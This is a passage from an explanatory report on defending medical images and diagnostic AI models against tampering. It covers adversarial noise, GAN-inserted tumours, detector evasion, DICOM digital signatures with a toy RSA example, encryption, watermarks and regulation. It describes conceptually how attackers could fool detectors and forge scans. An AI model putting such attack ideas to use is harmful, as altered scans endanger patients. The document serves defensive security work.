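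For PGD training, the corresponding figures in the two-class test were 45.4%, 43.3% and 42.1%. Stronger attacks hardly changed the result, which is good evidence that the protection is real. Adversarial training has an advantage here because every training step already includes an attack on the current model.

Tests of detectors have been less demanding than an attack by someone who knows how the detector works. Li and colleagues report that realistic image disturbances lowered their detector's performance by an average of only 0.99%, but those disturbances weren't chosen to deceive it. Testing on images from an unseen generator doesn't simulate such an attack either, because the generator's designers weren't trying to avoid detection. Forgers could even use a published detector to train a generator to evade it, just as a GAN's discriminator is used to train its generator.

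There is already evidence that attackers who use noise-like changes can adapt to detectors. Ashraf and colleagues describe an attack on X-ray and retinal models that hides the unusual internal values noise detectors rely on, and they report that it was effective.

In a fair test, the attacker knows how the defence works and, in the strictest version, also has its parameters. Secrecy may add some protection in practice, but suppliers sell the same software to many hospitals, and noise made to mislead one network often works on similar ones. The test should count an altered CT scan as a successful attack only if it produces the wrong diagnosis, passes the detector and satisfies a radiologist, because a change that helps with one of these may hurt another. A defence is still useful if an informed attacker can beat it only with visibly worse forgeries, since the radiologist is then more likely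 to notice them.

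## Proving where a medical image came from

A detector relies on a scan's pixels, so a better forgery may evade it. A hospital can avoid this problem by checking whether the file is still the one the scanner made. This check catches PGD noise, added tumours and erased ones, and it doesn't get harder as generators improve. Mirsky and colleagues call a digital signature from the scanner the best way to detect alterations like CT-GAN's.

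### Signing a scan

A digital signature needs a hash function and a pair of keys. The hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash. SHA-256, for example, always returns 256 binary digits. The scanner keeps one key private and gives the other, the public key, to anyone who needs it. After a scan, the scanner hashes the image, transforms the hash with its private key and stores the resulting signature in the file. The viewer or diagnostic model later hashes the received image, uses the public key to recover the scanner's hash from the signature, and compares the two hashes. If they differ, it should reject the image or warn the user.

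In RSA, the system that DICOM uses, the public key consists of two numbers, $n$ and $e$, and the private key is a third, $d$. For a hash $h$, the signature $s$ and the check are

$$s = h^d \bmod n \qquad\text{and}\qquad h = s^e \bmod n$$

where "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. Suppose a toy scanner has $n = 55$, $e = 3$ and $d = 27$. It hashes a four-pixel image by multiplying the pixels by 1, 2, 3 and 4, adding up the results and taking the remainder after division by 55. For the pixels 12, 200, 45 and 90 the sum is 907 and the hash is 27. The scanner computes $27^{27} \bmod 55 = 3$ and stores the 3. An attacker then brightens the third pixel by one grey level.

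| | Original | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 12, 200, 45, 90 | 12, 200, 46, 90 |
| Hash of the received image | 27 | 30 |
| Signature in the file | 3 | 3 |
| Hash recovered from the signature ($3^3 \bmod 55$) | 27 | 27 |
| Result | match | no match |

To pass the check, the attacker would have to replace the 3 with a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 30. The attacker can quickly find one, 35, by trying every number up to 55. But in practice $n$ usually has more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a number without the private key.

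The toy hash is also too weak. Raising the first pixel by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the sum unchanged, so the altered image would pass. With SHA-256, changing one pixel unpredictably flips about half of the hash's 256 bits, and no one has found two different files with the same hash.

### What DICOM supports

DICOM has included signatures since 2001, as Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer (2020) explain in *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging*. The file's header contains the signature and a certificate. The certificate links the public key to a named machine or manufacturer and is signed by an authority that the hospital trusts. Without a certificate, an attacker could sign an altered scan with a new key and supply the matching public key. Under the current rules (DICOM, 2026), each hospital decides how to issue and check certificates.

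One type of signature is added by the device that created the image. It lets people check, throughout the image's lifetime, that nobody has altered the pixels since then, but devices don't have to add it (DICOM, 2024). Another type records approval by a technician or doctor, whom the system identifies by a login or smart card (DICOM, 2026).

A signature protects only the parts of the file it covers. *Working with DICOM Digital Signatures*, the manual for the commercial software kit LEADTOOLS, explains that the signer chooses these parts. If the patient's name isn't among them, an attacker could change only the name on another patient's genuine scan and leave the signature valid. *Data Integrity of Radiology Images Over an Insecure Network Using AES Technique* describes a related gap in a different method, which stores encrypted check data with the scan. This method can detect added or missing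 slices and altered pixels, but not the replacement of the whole scan together with its check data.

The standard still allows two old hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, for which researchers have produced pairs of different files with the same hash. An attacker can exploit such a pair only by preparing both files before the scanner signs one of them. Someone who intercepts a finished scan would have to create a different file with the same hash, which remains impractical. Even so, these functions are a poor choice for images that a hospital may need to trust for decades.

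Signatures also expire, typically after a few years, because computers get faster and cryptographers find new weaknesses. This matters when a radiologist compares a new mammogram with one from eight years ago. Eichelberg and colleagues consider it impractical to re-sign a whole archive every few years. A hospital can instead send each hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs both. If a thief steals the scanner's key in 2026, a timestamp from 2024 still shows that the hash existed before the theft. The timestamp's signature eventually expires too, so the hospital must renew it. Eichelberg and colleagues also mention publishing the hashes in a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to change afterwards.

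The simplest way to defeat a signature is to delete it. In a hospital that uses both signed and unsigned images, an altered scan without a signature looks like any other unsigned scan. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the radiologist Benoit Desjardins therefore asks manufacturers for software that checks signatures routinely and warns the user when one is missing.

### Why so few scanners sign

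Mirsky and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they had not seen signatures used within a PACS, although some PACS suppliers offered them. Eichelberg and colleagues gave two explanations the following year. First, very few scanners could sign images, because hospitals had little reason to request the feature while their other equipment didn't support it, and manufacturers had little reason to add it without that demand. Second, hospitals lacked a manageable way to issue certificates to all their devices, renew them automatically and tell each device which ones to trust. *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* had named the lack of such a system, called a public key infrastructure, as an obstacle in 2007.

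The slow replacement of equipment is a bigger obstacle than missing software. A free toolkit from the German research institute OFFIS can create and check the scanner's type of signature (*SiCreatorProfile Class Reference*). Hardner (2026) quotes someone in the industry who puts the average working life of imaging equipment at seven to ten years and has seen some units that were about 20 years old. Even if every new scanner signed its images from now on, most hospitals would have a mixture of signed and unsigned scans for years.

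Eichelberg and colleagues describe a stopgap proposed by Kroll and colleagues, in which a small computer receives images from an old scanner, signs them and forwards them to the archive. This protects the images after the computer signs them, but not on the cable between it and the scanner. An attacker who altered a scan on that cable would get a valid signature on it.

No published survey appears to show how many hospitals sign their images in 2026, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. *Medico-legal considerations in post-mortem imaging data* (2026) still lists unencrypted DICOM transfers and outdated operating systems among the common weaknesses of radiology networks. Network encryption is easier to add than signatures because it doesn't need the scanner to support it, so hospitals that don't encrypt their transfers probably don't sign their images either.

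### What encryption and access control leave open

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects web traffic, encrypts data sent between two computers and detects changes made on the way. DICOM has supported it since 2000. TLS would stop someone on the hospital's network from reading or altering a scan as it is sent, if both computers check each other's certificates. Without these checks, the scanner could set up an encrypted connection to the attacker's computer.

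According to Mirsky and colleagues, hospitals don't encrypt this traffic because old scanners and databases may not support encryption, and because staff may believe that a network without a direct internet connection doesn't need it. Turning on TLS also doesn't guarantee that it works. In the authorised hospital test, the scanner sent one copy of the scan over TLS, but the researchers could still read its contents.

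TLS protects a file only while it is being sent. It doesn't prevent alterations in the archive or on the radiologist's computer, and it leaves the recipient no lasting proof that the file came from the scanner. Encrypting stored files helps against a thief who takes a disk, but less against an intruder who uses the archive's own software, which decrypts them. DICOM's encrypted file format also doesn't work with its network protocol, so a hospital must decrypt each file before sending it. Encrypting only the patient's details in the header protects privacy but leaves the pixels, usually more than 99% of the file, open to alteration.

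Access control limits who can open or change a scan. A hospital might let radiologists read images but not overwrite the originals, and let the diagnostic model read only the images it needs. Until 2004, DICOM gave workstations no way to send the user's identity to the archive. Security guidelines also recommend keeping a log of who opened or changed each file, but a capable intruder may try to alter the log as well.

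These measures don't stop someone who misuses legitimate rights or steals a password. Mirsky and colleagues cite a 2018 report that attributed 56% of attacks on health care to insiders. Signatures offer more protection here, because even an archive administrator with permission to change every scan can't produce a valid signature for an altered one without the scanner's private key.

### Fragile and robust watermarks

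A watermark is a faint signal hidden in an image's pixels. A fragile watermark is meant to break when anyone alters the image. In a simple version, software replaces the last binary digit of each pixel with one calculated from the rest of the image and a secret key. This changes each pixel's brightness by at most one grey level. If an attacker without the key redraws a square of 40 by 40 pixels, about half of its 1,600 last digits will be wrong, and their positions will show where the change is. Ordinary lossy compression, which discards fine detail to save space, would also break the watermark.

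A robust watermark is meant to survive such processing. The software can add or subtract a small amount $\alpha$ from each pixel $x_i$, following a secret pattern $w_i$ of $+1$s and $-1$s. To find the watermark again, it multiplies the marked pixels by the pattern and averages:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i (x_i + \alpha w_i) = \alpha + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i$$

The last term is close to zero in a large image because the random signs mostly cancel. Suppose a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image is rescaled to have an average brightness of zero, and its pixels typically differ from that average by 50 grey levels. The last term will be around $50/1{,}024 \approx 0.05$, so a watermark with $\alpha = 1$ is easy to detect.

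If an attacker draws a nodule in the 40 by 40 pixel square, only 0.15% of the pixels lose the watermark's pattern. The average falls from 1 to 0.9985, and the software still finds the watermark. A robust watermark can therefore show which hospital an image came from but not that it is unaltered.

The researchers who tested radiologists on X-rays generated by ChatGPT suggested invisible watermarks that record ownership, according to The Straits Times. Watermarks would help against an X-ray generated entirely from text, which would lack the hospital's watermark. They would do much less against CT-GAN, which leaves most of the original scan in place.

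Watermarks are harder to remove than signatures, but they change the image. Eichelberg and colleagues consider the loss of quality unacceptable for most medical images. Many designs therefore leave the diagnostically important region untouched and hide the watermark in the background, where it can carry a signature that authenticates the important region. But software can't reliably find that region in every type of scan, and a screening image may contain an important region that nobody has noticed yet.

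Watermarks could also disturb diagnostic models. If a cancer centre marks its scans and a general hospital doesn't, a model trained on both may learn to treat the watermark as a sign of cancer. Eichelberg and colleagues warn of this kind of shortcut but report no experiment measuring it. The lack of a common standard is a greater practical obstacle. Each method works differently, and the sender and recipient usually need to share a secret key. Mirsky and colleagues found no medical product that used watermarks.

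### False images with valid signatures

A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since it was signed with a particular key, but not that the image was accurate when it was signed. An attacker who controls the scanner's workstation, usually a Windows PC, could alter a scan before the software signs it. If an attacker put an adversarial patch on the camera lens, as Finlayson and colleagues imagined, the patch would be in the photograph from the start. A clinic committing insurance fraud may own the scanner and could scan a different person under the patient's name.

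Software inside the scanner can cause errors without any attacker. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) reports neuroradiologist Reza Forghani's warning that AI systems used to reconstruct images can add or remove artefacts. A signature added after reconstruction would still be valid for an image with these errors.

Anyone who steals the private key can sign any forgery. The hospital can revoke the certificate, but it then has to decide which earlier images to trust. Without timestamps, it may not be able to tell images the scanner signed before the theft from forgeries signed later. Special hardware that never releases the key reduces this risk, but an intruder on the workstation can still use the hardware to sign a false image.

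Legitimate processing can also invalidate a signature. Lossy compression changes the pixels, and removing a patient's name for a research study changes the header. One remedy is to sign the pixels and the patient's details separately, which DICOM allows. Alternatively, each program can check the old signature, make its change and add its own signature, but the recipient then has to trust every program that made a change. Software that shrinks images for a diagnostic model should check the signature first, since the smaller image won't match it.

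The check must also take place where the image is used. If the archive checks a signature and then sends the file over an unprotected network, an attacker can still alter it on the way to the model. Malware inside the viewing software could show a valid signature next to an altered picture. Eichelberg and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of protection, with signatures on the images and encrypted, authenticated connections between devices.

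### What professional bodies and regulators ask for

The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) published joint cybersecurity guidelines in August 2025, and four co-authors presented them at SIIM's 2026 meeting. SIIM's description of the session lists encryption, dividing the network into zones, access control and supplier oversight. AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity* adds backups, prompt software updates and lists of permitted programs. Radiology Business' *5 takeaways from new ACR, Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine cybersecurity guidance* reports that, for AI tools, the guidelines recommend encryption, checks that suppliers comply with security requirements, and monitoring for adversarial threats.

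The guidelines emphasize the attacks that hospitals report, such as ransomware and data theft, and keeping a department running during an outage. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches in US health care in 2025, but neither number measures altered scans. Po-Hao Chen, the guidelines' lead author, told the 2026 meeting that attacks on radiology departments had risen exponentially since 2000. Chen also said there were no published data on successful attacks, which makes the rise hard to check.

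SIIM's summary doesn't mention digital signatures. The guidelines are meant to replace the American College of Radiology's older *ACR–AAPM–SIIM Practice Parameter for Electronic Medical Information Privacy and Security*, which listed digital signing as a way to establish who created a record and to stop that person from denying it later. It also advised organisations to assume that intruders had already got in. That is a reason to use signatures, because they remain useful after an intruder has reached the archive. But the document was explicitly educational and did not set a legal standard.

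Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires makers of new internet-capable devices to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities and to keep the device and related systems secure. *Cybersecurity and the Digital-Health* (2021) notes that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes a PACS as a medical device. The FDA also issues non-binding guidance. Its guidance on cybersecurity in applications for approval recommends that devices verify that incoming data hasn't changed in transit or storage. Its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, from January 2025, lists inputs crafted to mislead a model among the threats that manufacturers should consider.

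The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to develop software with information security in mind and to specify protection against unauthorised access, but it doesn't mention adversarial images. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, addresses them by calling for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a high-risk system's model "make a mistake". PGD noise easily fits this description. A CT-GAN nodule fits it less clearly, because the model may describe the false image correctly, although the Act's broader cybersecurity duties could still apply. Neither the European nor the American rules specifically require a scanner to sign its images.

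### Checks outside the file

Doctors can also compare a suspicious scan with other evidence about the patient. Radiology Business reports that Desjardins and colleagues advise radiologists who suspect tampering with a scan's header to consult the patient's earlier images. This comparison can also help detect altered pixels, within the limits already seen with mammograms, but an intruder in the archive might alter the earlier scans too. A copy on the scanner itself, or an old written report kept in another system, is more independent of the archive.

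A repeat scan is stronger evidence if it comes from a different machine and the doctor reads it before it crosses the same network. Otherwise, an attacker who still controls the network could add the nodule again. Ultrasound or MRI can avoid the radiation of a second CT scan, but neither shows every condition well. A biopsy can show that a tumour is fake, but the needle can miss a real one, so a negative result doesn't prove that someone altered the scan.

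Mirsky and colleagues caution that doctors sometimes treat a patient based on a scan alone, because the condition is urgent or doesn't show up on other tests. A hospital could require independent confirmation before any irreversible treatment based on a single scan, except in emergencies. This would add little work where a biopsy is already routine.

Such a rule would not help a patient whose tumour an attacker had erased. Persistent symptoms or an abnormal blood test might still lead a doctor to order another scan, but most patients in screening have neither, and their next examination may be a year or more away. A signature check applies to scans that look clear as well as those that show disease.
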